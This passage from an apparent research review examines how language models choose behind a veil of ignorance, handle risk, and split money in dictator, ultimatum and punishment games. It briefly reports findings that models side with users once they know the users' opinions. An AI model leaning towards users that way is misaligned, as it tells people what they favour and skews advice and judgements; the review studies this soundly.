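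In the third survey the veil is partly lifted: the model is told its current society and income group, then chooses whether to stay or move. Only 43 of 782 choices were for D, compared with almost half in the second survey. This drop can't be attributed to the lifted veil alone, because the options had also changed. C was now available only with high mobility, and B only with moderate mobility.

A comparison within the third survey avoids that problem. In A's low-income group, 78 of 100 choices were for C, compared with 61 of 100 in its high-income group. The survey also distinguished a "high" and a "low" group in D, where both earn $40,000, and the figures were 84 of 100 and 70 of 99. The labels alone shifted the choices by about 13 percentage points, almost as much as the 17 points in A, where the groups' incomes differ by $90,000. To isolate the veil's effect, a researcher would have to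 keep the model and the options fixed and change only what the prompt reveals about the chooser's position.

### Whose position the veil hides

Such an experiment might find no effect. *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) argues that a language model could come closer than any person to the chooser Rawls imagined. A wealthy person who reasons behind a veil still has a lifetime's experience of being wealthy. A model has no class, childhood or biography to set aside, and it loses nothing when taxes rise. It has learned from the writing of people in many social positions. Rawls sought impartiality by removing identities, and Neuman suggests that a model might approach it by accumulating them, which he calls a "view from everywhere".

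Neuman adds that a model can lack an identity and still reflect a particular culture. Affluent, literate people with institutional connections produce a disproportionate share of the text that models learn from, and developers then train the models further towards answers that human raters prefer. A model that recommends helping the poor may be applying the difference principle, but it may also be averaging the opinions in its training text, repeating the views of educated professionals, or using language that its developers rewarded. Neuman promises data on these questions in his abstract, but the draft contains no results.

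A language model has no race or gender of its own, but other people's can still affect its decisions. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested models on 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each decision had versions that stated the person's race and gender and a version that left both out. Adding the information changed GPT-4.1's answers by 3.85 logits on average, enough to multiply or divide the odds of a yes by about 47. For the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the factor was about 4. Much of this change followed no consistent pattern, but some of it favoured particular groups, and both models still favoured Black people after being told to ignore race.

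The models also tended to side with the user once they knew the user's opinion, so a veil of ignorance could hide information about the user. The model has no income, but the person asking usually does, and a model that leans towards users may favor their income bracket. Christian and Mazor did not test this. A researcher could do so by asking for a fair tax schedule on behalf of a user who earns $20,000, a user who earns $200,000 and a user who mentions no income.

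How an experimenter imposes the veil also matters. When Christian and Mazor asked models to answer as if they had not known the person's race and gender, some of the differences between groups shrank. But GPT-4.1's answers were 9.24 logits from those it gave when it really did not know, further away than with no instruction. Showing the models the answer of a fresh copy that had never seen the information worked much better. It is therefore safer to leave a wealthy landlord out of the prompt than to cast the model as one and then tell it to forget this.

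Neuman's qualification is better supported than his main claim. Phi4 and gemma3 chose different societies from the same menu, and in the group replication the Chinese models chose maximin far more often than the Gemini models did. If having no biography were enough for impartiality, models behind the same veil should agree. Leaving a position out of the prompt does not remove what a model learned in training. Neuman proposes to study this by comparing models before and after the later stages of training, and by presenting dilemmas about invented peoples, the Orins, Belans and Taves, so that a model cannot rely on associations with familiar groups.

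### Caution or concern for the worst-off

The models may also give different answers because some are more risk-averse than others, so it helps to know how each model chooses between gambles that don't involve justice.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investment portfolios with a one-letter answer. They assumed that a model values a portfolio with expected return $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, both in per cent, at

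$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

and estimated $\beta$, which is positive for a model that is averse to risk. It was positive for all twelve, from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. To see what the range means, compare a portfolio that returns 10 per cent with a standard deviation of 30 against one that returns 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 15. A chooser takes the riskier one if $\beta$ is below 0.0067, so Qwen would take it and Ministral would not.

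Newer models look less cautious. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models a choice between a sure amount and a 50% chance of 20 tokens (here, units of play money), and recorded the sure amount at which each model stopped choosing the gamble. A model that maximises expected tokens and takes the sure option in a tie switches between 9 and 10, so its switching point is estimated as 9.5. Most models scored close to that when they played for themselves. Claude Opus 5 was a little more cautious, at 9.10, and Llama 4 Maverick was risk-seeking, at 10.44. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) likewise found that models mostly followed expected value but usually took the sure option when both options had the same expected value.

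Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models simply calculate the expected value. Older OpenAI models came closer to risk neutrality when they could reason before answering, which fits this explanation. The change may be recent, since *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) found no significant difference in risk aversion among versions from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1.

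Higher stakes made the leading models more cautious. When the gamble paid either half or one and a half times a stated sum, GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10, but at $10 million it gave up about 8 per cent of the expected value for a certain payment. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up 10 per cent at $10 and 24 per cent at $10 million, the largest figure for any model.

To make a choice like phi4's, and prefer D's certain $40,000 to an even chance of C's $50,000 or $35,000, a chooser who ranks gambles by the power mean would need an exponent of about −3 or lower. The same chooser would give up about 38 per cent of the expected value in the gamble that Sonnet 5 faced, far more than Sonnet 5 did at any stake. If one of the tested models chose D, its caution about money would be a poor explanation, provided that it treats a question about society like a bet. Phi4 was not among the models tested, so caution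 could still explain its choice.

A better experiment would directly separate caution from concern for the worst-off. Weidinger and colleagues describe one that the economist Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch ran with people, who chose behind a veil either for themselves alone or for a group. Participants gave the worst-off position more priority when their choice affected others. Their own risk was the same in both cases, so the extra priority must reflect concern for other people.

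It makes sense to have a model choose for strangers, since it has no real income at stake in either version, but that alone does not remove caution. Mikaelson and colleagues found that five of the nine models took fewer risks for a human than for themselves. Kimi K3, for example, switched at 9.60 tokens for itself and at 7.76 for a human. At least one of the choices must therefore involve no risk for anybody. Three prompts that use the incomes from societies B and D would meet this requirement.

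| Who receives the income | Choice | Risk | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stranger | An even chance of $60,000 or $30,000, or $40,000 for certain | Yes | No |
| Two strangers whose places are already fixed | $60,000 for one and $30,000 for the other, or $40,000 each | No | Yes |
| The model and one other person, behind a veil | An even chance of either place in B, or $40,000 each in D | Yes | Yes |

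A model that chooses the certain $40,000 for one stranger but the unequal split for two is cautious about risk and favours a higher total. A model with the opposite pattern is sensitive to how income is distributed, although it might favour equality itself or only a higher lowest income. Repeating the third prompt, once telling the model it has the high income and once the low, would add the comparison missing from the poster. The experimenter should also swap the order of the options, because Buchanan and Foster found that most of their open models favoured whichever portfolio came first when the two were identical.

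Buchanan and Foster also trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to two chosen levels of risk aversion, and these copies could be asked to choose a society behind the veil. If both chose the same society, caution about money would probably not explain the choice. If the more cautious copy moved towards D and the other towards A, their choices would mostly reflect their attitudes to risk.

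## How much models give away in dictator games

Behind a veil of ignorance, choosing to help the worst-off may be a precaution, because the chooser could turn out to be one of them. Dictators don't need that precaution, since they know exactly how much each player will end up with. But they do have a reason to be selfish, because they keep whatever they don't give away. Several language models nevertheless give away half or more of the money, well above the human average, though it is hard to tell whether this is generosity.

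### What people give

Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-study combined 129 papers covering more than 41,000 individual games. On average, dictators gave away 28 per cent of the money, but 36 per cent gave nothing, 17 per cent gave exactly half and 5 per cent gave everything. These figures imply that the remaining 42 per cent gave about a third on average.

A model could match the human average of 28 per cent without behaving like a group of people. It could give 28 per cent in every run, or it could keep everything in 72 runs out of 100 and give everything away in the other 28. In both cases it would never split the money equally, though about one person in six does.

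The average also depends on how experimenters run the game. In early experiments with the basic version, dictators gave about 20 per cent. Hoffman and colleagues found in the 1990s that giving fell by about half under double-blind conditions, in which not even the experimenter can tell who gave what, so some human generosity probably comes from a wish to look decent.

Engel's results have mostly held up. FORRT's *Dictator games*, a record of attempts to reproduce the meta-study, lists a 2014 reanalysis by Zhang and Ortmann that disputes one finding. Engel found that letting dictators take money from the other player as well as give it had no significant effect, but Zhang and Ortmann found that this option reduces giving. People who can only give may feel that the experimenter expects a gift, and a prompt that mentions only sharing could have a similar effect on a model.

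### Half, and often more than half

Brookins and DeBacker had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, play the dictator game in 2023. According to *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (2024), a review of such experiments, the model gave more on average than people do. It never kept the whole sum, whereas more than a third of human dictators do.

Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, tested eight models from eight companies. In the basic task, the model had to assume that it had $10 and decide how to divide it between itself and "a participant". The researchers wrote ten versions of this instruction by hand, all meant to be neutral, and ran each version ten times at a temperature of 1, which gave up to 100 answers per model in each setting. They then varied the amount, the unit and the system prompt (a standing instruction that a developer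 places before the user's message).

Most of the models typically gave half, and when they didn't, they tended to give more. Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B frequently made these "hyper-fair" offers of more than half. Qwen 2.5 7B was the exception and more often kept the larger share. The results appear as charts without an average for each model, but a typical gift of 50 per cent is 22 percentage points above the human average.

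Some models were much more consistent than others. DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3 Haiku rarely moved far from an equal split, whatever the wording, amount or unit. Gemini's and Grok's answers varied widely, as did Mixtral 8x7B's to some extent. Gemini became more generous as the amount rose, whereas people become less generous. It also gave away far more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" than when it called it "Bitcoin". Both names refer to the same currency, so at least part of Gemini's generosity reflected the wording rather than a principle of fairness.

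Short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference to how much most models gave. Long ones taken from the DeepSeek and Grok chatbots made GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini and Llama markedly more generous, but a long one taken from Claude did not. The paper is inconsistent about Llama, which it also lists among the models that did not change significantly.

Each model replied in free text and then converted its own reply into two numbers, the amount it kept and the amount it gave. If a model swapped the numbers, a selfish split would be recorded as a generous one, or the reverse. This error can't affect an equal split, so the finding that models usually give half is more reliable than the findings about which ones give more or less. Einwiller and colleagues considered using several models as judges but decided against it to keep the procedure simple.

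### Agents that are supposed to resemble people

A researcher who wants models to stand in for human volunteers needs some models to give nothing, and one way to try to produce that variety is to assign personas. Ma (2024), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, gave models different demographic traits and personalities, varied the framing of the game, and compared the results with human behaviour. Assigning a human-like identity was not enough to produce human-like behaviour. How closely an agent's giving matched people's depended on the model and the prompt, with no clear pattern, so Ma does not conclude that models are generally more or less generous than people.

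The study began in 2024 and models have changed a great deal since then, so it is now mainly of historical interest, even though a journal published it only in March 2026. A newer test reached a similarly negative result. For *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran twelve open-weight models through several classic experiments in August 2026. Eleven played 300 dictator games each, in six runs of 50, at a temperature of 0.7. The twelfth, a small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, completed only three runs.

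Bin Tareaf took Engel's 28 per cent as the human benchmark and decided in advance that a model would count as matching it if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the model's average lay entirely between 23 and 33 per cent. None of the twelve models met this criterion.

This doesn't show that all twelve models were too generous. The article reports that they missed the dictator benchmark, but not how much they gave or how much each model's answers varied. A model would fail whether it always split equally or always kept everything. In the ultimatum game, the same models' average offers ranged from 20 to 60 per cent, so they may well have missed the dictator benchmark in different directions.

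The test was also quite strict. The dictators in early experiments who gave about 20 per cent would have failed it. With only three runs, DeepSeek-R1 would have failed even with an average of exactly 28 per cent, unless the standard deviation between its runs was below about three percentage points. In the ultimatum game, its standard deviation was five percentage points.

The test was lenient in one respect: it checked only the average, so a model could have passed without ever keeping everything. Bin Tareaf acknowledges that comparing averages is weaker than comparing full distributions, and that the human data come overwhelmingly from university participants in Europe, North America and Israel. A model that misses the benchmark might still resemble people elsewhere. All twelve models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the results don't show how the strongest current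 models would play.

### Why a gift from a model is hard to read

Models play for hypothetical money, so they lose nothing by giving it away, which could explain the hyper-fair offers. Some of Einwiller and colleagues' prompts replaced the money with litres of water or kilograms of rice. A language model can't use either, so giving all of it to the participant would be sensible rather than generous. The same is true of dollars unless the prompt gives the model something to spend them on.

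Models sometimes respond to imaginary money as if the amount mattered. In Mikaelson and colleagues' gambles, the leading models became more cautious as the hypothetical stakes rose. An equal split of $10 in a dictator game doesn't show whether a model responded to its own share in this way or ignored it.

Half is also the familiar answer, because models learn from a lot of text about sharing equally, including accounts of dictator games. Developers then train them towards answers that people approve of. Einwiller and colleagues mention training biases, a lack of self-interest and a reliance on fairness as a safe answer as possible explanations that are difficult to separate. They also found that DeepSeek used more words such as "because" and "therefore" when it proposed an equal split than when it favoured one side. This may mean that it reasoned more carefully about equal splits, but it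 could also have repeated the kind of justification that is common in training text without weighing the alternatives.

The prompt may also not say whose money the model is dividing. "Assume you have $10" could mean that the model earned the money, received it from an experimenter, or is holding it for a user. If it belongs to the user, giving half to a stranger isn't generous, and the user could reasonably object.

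People seem to judge a decision differently when a model makes it for somebody else. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants rated how acceptable decisions were when a person made them and when a model made them on a person's behalf. They found a low offer in the dictator game less acceptable from a model than from a person, but they also found this for a high offer in the ultimatum game. So people may not want a model to be as generous as possible with its user's money.

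An experimenter could easily remove this ambiguity by repeating the same split with the money belonging in turn to the model, the user, and the experimenter. If a model gave away half in every case, it would probably be applying a rule about splitting sums of money. If it gave away less when the money was the user's, its generosity would depend on whose money it was.

### Withholding money as punishment

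A dictator may also give because of who the other player is or what they have done. Vitali and Banaji studied this in a pilot experiment for *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), repeating an experiment Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji ran with people in 2019. The human participants and the models read about a man and a woman who had both performed surgery, said who they thought was more likely to be a doctor, and then read the opinion of a "Person X". In one condition, Person X made the statistical judgement that the man was more likely to be a doctor because more doctors are men. In the other, Person X gave the egalitarian answer that both were equally likely.

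Participants rated Person X's judgement for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence on a scale from 1 to 7. They then received 30 cents and could share any amount with Person X. The human participants received real money, while the models were only told in the prompt that they had it. There were 402 people, and each model took part in 420 separate conversations at a temperature of 1, with half of the conversations in each condition.

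| Who gave | Average gift to statistical speaker | Average gift to egalitarian speaker | Rating of statistical speaker | Rating of egalitarian speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.92 cents | 9.84 cents | 2.49 | 6.34 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 cents | 15 cents | 1.01 | 7.00 |
| GPT-4o | 13.98 cents | 14.86 cents | 2.76 | 5.99 |

Claude gave the egalitarian speaker exactly half in all 210 conversations and the statistical speaker nothing in all 210. GPT-4o usually gave each speaker half. Its averages imply that it gave nothing to the statistical speaker in 14 of 210 conversations and to the egalitarian speaker in 2 of 210. People gave anywhere from nothing to the full 30 cents, but neither model ever gave more than half.

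Combining the two conditions would hide this difference. Claude's overall average would be 7.5 cents, or 25 per cent, compared with about 23 per cent for people. That is close to Engel's 28 per cent and would meet Bin Tareaf's criterion for the average. But Claude's answers follow a strict rule that depends on Person X's opinion, whereas people who had read the same opinion gave widely different amounts.

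GPT-4o's gifts also did not match its ratings. It rated the statistical speaker about as harshly as people did, but still shared the money almost equally. A researcher who looked only at the gifts would conclude that GPT-4o had little objection to the statistical speaker. Claude's gifts did match its ratings. This may be partly because the model rated Person X before sharing the money, in the same conversation, so giving nothing was consistent with what it had just written.

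The experiment had no neutral recipient, so we can't be sure whether givers were punishing one speaker or rewarding the other. Punishment seems more likely for Claude, which gave one speaker nothing, because models usually give a stranger half. It also seems more likely for people, who gave the egalitarian speaker 33 per cent, not far above Engel's average, and the statistical speaker only 13 per cent.

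It is less clear whether Claude was punishing a mistake, a sexist opinion, or both. Vitali and Banaji argue that models condemn others for the kind of statistical reasoning they use themselves. But in a separate experiment in the same study, both models almost always put the chance of a nurse performing surgery at zero. If only doctors perform surgery, a man and a woman who have both performed it are both certainly doctors. So on the models' own estimates, the egalitarian speaker was right and the statistical speaker was wrong. People thought that some nurses do perform surgery, so by their estimates the statistical speaker had a better case.

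### What a split can say about justice

Even with people, the size of a gift is weak evidence of what they think is just. Someone who gives $2 of $10 may believe that half would be fair but want the money, or may think that the person given the $10 is entitled to keep most of it. Ma notes that researchers also disagree about whether giving in the laboratory predicts generosity elsewhere. One study found a modest correlation with real-life behaviour, and another found none.

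An equal split by a model is hard to interpret because it fits too many theories. Suppose the dictator has $12 and the recipient has nothing. A maximin chooser gives $6, because any other split leaves someone with less than $6. An egalitarian also gives $6, as does a utilitarian who thinks each extra dollar matters less to someone who already has more. A utilitarian who only adds up the money has no preference, because the total is always $12. A sufficientarian's choice depends on how much each player needs, which the standard game does not specify.

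Small changes to the game would distinguish between most of these choosers. In the table, one version gives the recipient $4 at the start, and another doubles every dollar the dictator gives away. The table shows how much of $12 each chooser would give, assuming the chooser considers only the money in the game and, except in the first and last rows, counts both players equally.

| Chooser | Standard game | Recipient already has $4 | Gifts are doubled |
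|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about own money | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Always gives half | $6 | $6 | $6 |
| Egalitarian or maximin | $6 | $4 | $4 |
| Utilitarian, with logarithmic utility | $6 | $4 | $6 |
| Utilitarian, counting money | Any amount | Any amount | $12 |
| Cares only about the recipient | $12 | $12 | $12 |

A model that has only learned to give half would give $6 in all three versions. In the second version, that would leave the recipient with $10 and the dictator with $6, which no longer looks like a concern for equality. Egalitarian and maximin choosers still make the same choices here. As with the income menus, adding an equal option that leaves everyone poorer would distinguish the two.

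Hyper-fair offers in the standard game are harder to reconcile with a theory of justice that counts both players equally. If Gemini gives away $9 of $12 instead of splitting it evenly, the lowest payoff falls from $6 to $3, the split is less equal, and the total is unchanged. The offer makes sense if the model's own payoff counts for less than the recipient's. A language model may reasonably see itself that way, but the offer is then little evidence of how it would divide money between two people. Researchers can study that more directly by having the model divide money between two strangers.

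## What models offer, accept and punish in ultimatum games

Unlike a dictator, a proposer in an ultimatum game can't ignore what the other player thinks of a split, because a responder who rejects the offer leaves both of them with nothing. The game therefore measures both how much a proposer offers and how little a responder will accept. Some language models look generous as proposers but interested only in money as responders.

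### What the two decisions reveal

Human proposers offer more than the minimum and human responders reject some offers, whereas payoff-maximising players would make and accept a minimal offer. Araujo and Uhlig (2026) note in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, a University of Chicago working paper, that human proposers offer slightly more than 40 per cent on average and most often offer half. Responders reject about 16 per cent of offers overall, according to a 2004 meta-analysis by Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, but they reject offers below 20 per cent about half the time, according to Colin Camerer's textbook *Behavioral Game Theory* (2003).

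Given these rejections, even a selfish proposer should offer people a substantial share. If the sum is $100, an offer of $20 with an even chance of rejection earns the proposer $40 on average, while an offer of $40 that almost everyone accepts earns nearly $60. Fear of rejection alone could therefore explain an offer of 40 per cent.

A rejection is clearer evidence of aversion to unfairness, because it costs the responder money and, in a single game with a stranger, brings nothing in return. It is also hard to defend on most theories of justice. Accepting $20 of $100 leaves the players with $80 and $20, and rejecting it leaves them both with nothing, so a utilitarian and a maximin chooser would accept. A sufficientarian would have no reason to reject, since rejecting gives nobody enough. A responder who rejects must either value equality enough to accept levelling down or want to punish the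 proposer for breaking a norm. A model's rejection is weaker evidence, because the model loses no real money.

### Six models in both roles

Araujo and Uhlig asked six models to divide $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. The model proposed a split either for itself or as advice to a user, and the prompt described the responder as either a person or another AI model. In separate prompts, the researchers asked for the lowest share that the model, or the user it was advising, should accept. They ran each combination 50 times without personas and discarded answers in which the two amounts did not add up to the total. The other player existed only as a description in the prompt, so no offer reached a responder.

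| Model | Average offer | Average lowest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

GPT-5 mini came closest to the payoff-maximising prediction in both roles, and the size of the sum did not affect its decisions. In one run, it reasoned that a rational responder should accept anything above zero, so offering 1 per cent would maximise the return. That makes sense if the responder reasons the same way, but GPT-5 mini also advised users facing a person to offer only about 3 or 4 per cent. Most people would probably reject that, so the advice is poor even for a user who only wants money.

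DeepSeek was the most human-like proposer, at least when it faced a person. It offered people about half at every stake, whether it played for itself or for a user. When it played for itself against another AI, its offers fell from about half of $10 to roughly 6 per cent of $10,000.

The two Llama models and Mistral often made hyper-fair offers. Llama 3.3's average offer of 44 per cent is close to human offers, but it combines very different offers depending on whose money was being divided. Araujo and Uhlig estimate that, when the sum was $10 and the responder was another AI, the model offered about 92 per cent of its own money but advised a user to offer about 20 per cent. DeepSeek, GPT-5 mini and the smaller Llama also offered less when the money was the user's, though the difference was much smaller. This suggests that at least some of the models' generosity in dictator games also depends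 on whether the prompt presents the money as the model's or the user's.

Fear of rejection may explain some hyper-fair offers. When Mistral advised a user to keep $1 of $10 and give $9 to another AI, its stated reason was that this would maximise the chance of getting something. But the lowest share Mistral itself would accept averaged 47 per cent, so a copy of it would usually have accepted an even split. Araujo and Uhlig warn that a model's stated reasons are not reliable evidence of how it reached an offer. Some of these reasons were wrong, such as the claim that an altruistic split is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. A proposer can gain by offering less if the responder would accept less.

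The researchers suspect that hyper-fair offers come from training that rewards helpfulness and politeness, but they did not compare the same model before and after that training.

Four of the six models offered people more than they offered other AIs, which makes sense if people are more likely to reject low offers. Gemma offered people about 24 percentage points less. Higher stakes made DeepSeek, Mistral and both Llama models less generous on average, but Gemma more generous. The type of player and the size of the sum together account for more than 80 per cent of the variation in offers for every model except GPT-5 mini and Mistral, so most of the models were predictable, though each followed a different pattern.

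### How much the proposers gave up

Araujo and Uhlig also calculated how much money each proposer could have kept and how much it lost by offering too much or too little. If $m$ is the lowest percentage the responder will accept and $k$ is the percentage the proposer ends up with, the share of the possible payoff that the proposer gives up is

$$\frac{(100-m)-k}{100-m}$$

If the offer is below $m$, the responder rejects it and $k$ is zero. The researchers assumed that a person accepts 25 per cent or more. For an AI responder, they used the average minimum that the same model had named in the corresponding situation.

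On this measure, Llama 3.3 gave up about 96 per cent of the possible payoff when it played for itself, mostly by offering too much. GPT-5 mini gave up only 8 per cent against another AI but about 60 per cent against a person, because many of its offers fell below the assumed minimum. DeepSeek's advice to users facing an AI lost the entire possible payoff. It told them to offer about 10 per cent, but when it played the AI responder, its own minimum was between about 13 and 27 per cent, depending on the stake.

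These losses depend heavily on the assumed minimums. An even split with a person counts as giving up a third of the possible payoff, since the proposer keeps 50 per cent instead of 75, and a typical human offer of 40 per cent counts as giving up a fifth. But some people reject offers above 25 per cent, so offering more may improve the chance of acceptance, which the measure doesn't take into account.

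Treating a model's average minimum as a strict cut-off can also mislead. GPT-5 mini's advice to users facing another AI supposedly lost 96 per cent of the possible payoff. Its average offer in that situation was around 0.7 per cent and its average minimum around 0.8 per cent, so most offers must have fallen just short of the cut-off. But a few high answers can easily raise an average that close to zero, so many individual runs would probably have accepted the offers.

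Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the models were not trying to maximise the proposer's payoff. That is convincing for Llama 3.3, which gave away nearly everything, but a better explanation for GPT-5 mini is that it tried to and misjudged what people would accept.

### Differences between developers

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran a much larger comparison of 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including the ultimatum game, the dictator game and third-party punishment. In ultimatum games, OpenAI's newest models again made low offers, while Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 per cent, close to the human average of 40 per cent that the paper uses as its benchmark.

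The same difference appeared in the Nash demand game, in which two players each claim a share and both get nothing if the claims together exceed the total. Anthropic's models claimed 32 to 41 per cent, and OpenAI's newest models claimed more. A player who claims 35 per cent may be modest or may fear that the claims will exceed the total, so a claim in this game, much like an ultimatum offer, can reflect more than one motive.

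The offers in Affonso's games are not directly comparable with those in the Chicago study, because most of the games last ten rounds and both players see all earlier moves. A proposer can therefore make a generous offer to build goodwill, and a responder can reject a low one to get a better offer next time. The strongest models also played each game only once against each opponent, so their individual figures are imprecise.

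Affonso's most striking results are changes in cooperation between model generations, in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Among OpenAI's small models, the cooperation rate fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 nano. Among Google's models, it rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Affonso also found that models that cooperated more did not claim less when they bargained, so these changes are not evidence of similar changes in fairness.

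### Rejections under induced emotions

Earlier experiments found that people reject unfair offers more often when they are sad than when they are happy or neutral, and that disgust also increases rejections, even when the mood has nothing to do with the offer. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same happens in models that reason before answering. They focused on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and had it respond to splits that ranged from slightly to highly unfair.

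The researchers induced emotions either by describing an emotion in the prompt and asking the model to simulate it, or by adding a pattern associated with the emotion to the model's internal activations while it worked out its answer. Qwen3 rejected more unfair offers under sadness and disgust, as people do.

A model's behaviour can shift in the same direction as people's but by a different amount. In a separate task about gambles, prompts that described even mild fear made the model refuse every gamble, a far more extreme response than people's. Changing the model's activations had smaller and more graded effects, but these were less reliable.

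The emotion was unrelated to how the money was divided, so the extra rejections can't reflect a different judgement of the splits. It is therefore risky to treat one rejection rate as a model's settled view of fairness. Tak and colleagues also found that models often failed basic tests of consistent preference when they answered without reasoning first. For example, a consistent chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If a model fails such tests, its stated minimum share may not reflect a stable preference.

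### Paying to punish a split between others

A responder who rejects a low offer may be angry at being treated badly. Third-party punishment removes this motive by having an onlooker judge a split between two other players. In the version that researchers have tested most thoroughly on models, Player 1 divides $30 with Player 2, and the onlooker has $10. The onlooker can accept the split and keep the $10, or pay a fee to reduce Player 1's earnings to zero. Player 2 gets the same amount either way.

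If Player 1 keeps $27 and punishment costs $1, punishing changes the three players' payoffs from $27, $3 and $10 to $0, $3 and $9. The total falls from $40 to $12 and the lowest payoff from $3 to zero, so punishment fails by both the utilitarian and the maximin standard and makes sense mainly as a way to enforce a norm.

In *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran 60 trials of this task with five models and 54 people. They varied the split and the fee, and gave the models demographic details and personality traits. People punished less often when the split was fairer or the fee was higher. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o behaved most like people, although both punished very unfair splits more often. DeepSeek-V3 often punished unfair splits, largely regardless of the fee, while Qwen 2.5 7B rarely punished.

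In *Are LLMs Socially Adaptive?*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the 60-round task with ten newer models and 1,017 people, using points instead of dollars. The fee ranged from 1 to 9 of the onlooker's 10 points.

| Participant | Punishment rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 57.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.9% |
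| GPT-4.1 | 44.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.3% |
| People | 35.1% |
| GPT-5 | 32.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.2% |

Lei and colleagues compared these rates with scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult expert questions. They argue that moderately capable models enforce norms rigidly, while the most capable ones become lenient in a human-like way. Their evidence is thin. They report a rank correlation of −0.56 between capability and punishment, but with only ten models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 9 times in 100. The four models that punished most all come from two developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, so how those companies train their models might explain the pattern equally well. Gemini 3 Pro's rate is also 22 percentage points below the human rate, almost as far as Qwen3 Thinking's is above it, so its leniency is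 not especially human-like.

These rates also come from models playing characters. Each agent had a profile built from traits such as age, depressive symptoms and sensitivity to injustice. A sample prompt told the agent to forget that it was an AI and to make decisions that reflected its conscientiousness and prosocial values, which may well have encouraged it to punish. The sampling temperature does not seem to matter, since no punishment rate changed by as much as one percentage point when the researchers reran six of the models at temperature 0.

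The human comparison is limited because about 82 per cent of the participants were in China and their average age was under 24. As with average gifts in dictator games, a similar overall rate doesn't show that GPT-5 punished the same splits at the same fees as people did, so Zhou and colleagues' breakdown by split and fee is more informative.

### Deciding for somebody else

*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* found that people judge some decisions, such as low dictator offers, differently when a model makes them for a user. Representative samples of 1,153 people in Britain and 1,505 in the United States rated the social appropriateness of each decision from −1 to 1 and could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer. The ratings therefore show what people believe others approve of, which may differ from their private opinions.

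The British participants rated how appropriate it was to choose each of eleven splits of £10 in a dictator game. They rated an equal split highest whether a person or a model chose it, but they rated eight of the splits lower when a model made the decision. The equal split scored about 0.2 lower, so delegating the decision apparently made it less acceptable even when the result was fair.

In the ultimatum game, the American participants rated only how appropriate it was to reject offers. They found it no more appropriate to reject a low offer from a model than the same offer from a person, but more appropriate to reject an offer of 6 or more out of 10 if it came from a model. The researchers suggest that people consider such an offer unfair to the user. If so, even some of the people who stood to gain from Llama's and Mistral's hyper-fair offers would not welcome them.

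Participants rated a person rejecting an offer and a model doing so on a person's behalf without a significant difference. They rated the model slightly lower when it rejected the worst offers, but this could be due to chance. This suggests that people do not mind a model enforcing fairness for its user, though it does not show whether the user benefits.

In a single game with a stranger, a user who only wants money should accept any positive offer. Llama 3.2's advice was to insist on at least half, so a user who followed it would turn down an offer of $4 out of $10, about what the average human proposer offers. A user who followed GPT-5 mini's advice to accept almost anything would get the $4.

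But many people would rather have nothing than accept an insulting offer, and a model that accepts $1 for them overrides that preference. The offer alone doesn't show whether the user is one of them. The model can address this by asking the user for a minimum in advance or, if there is time, relaying a low offer and letting the user decide. Without such an instruction, accepting seems the better default in a one-off game, because rejecting gives up the user's money to punish the proposer, which the user may not want.

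In repeated dealings, however, a model can earn more for its user if proposers know it will reject low offers. If they learn that it accepts anything, they have no reason to offer more than a cent. Against a selfish proposer who knew its average minimum, GPT-5 mini would get its user about 23 cents of $100, and Mistral would get about $47. Mistral's high minimum only helps if proposers know about it. If a proposer who doesn't know offers $40 in good faith, Mistral will refuse and its user will get nothing.

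A user who wants a model to hold out for a fair share should therefore give it a specific minimum and have it announce that minimum before the other side makes an offer. A fixed minimum would also be safer than relying on the model's own sense of fairness, which in Qwen3 changed with an emotion unrelated to the offer.

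## How models divide goods among other people

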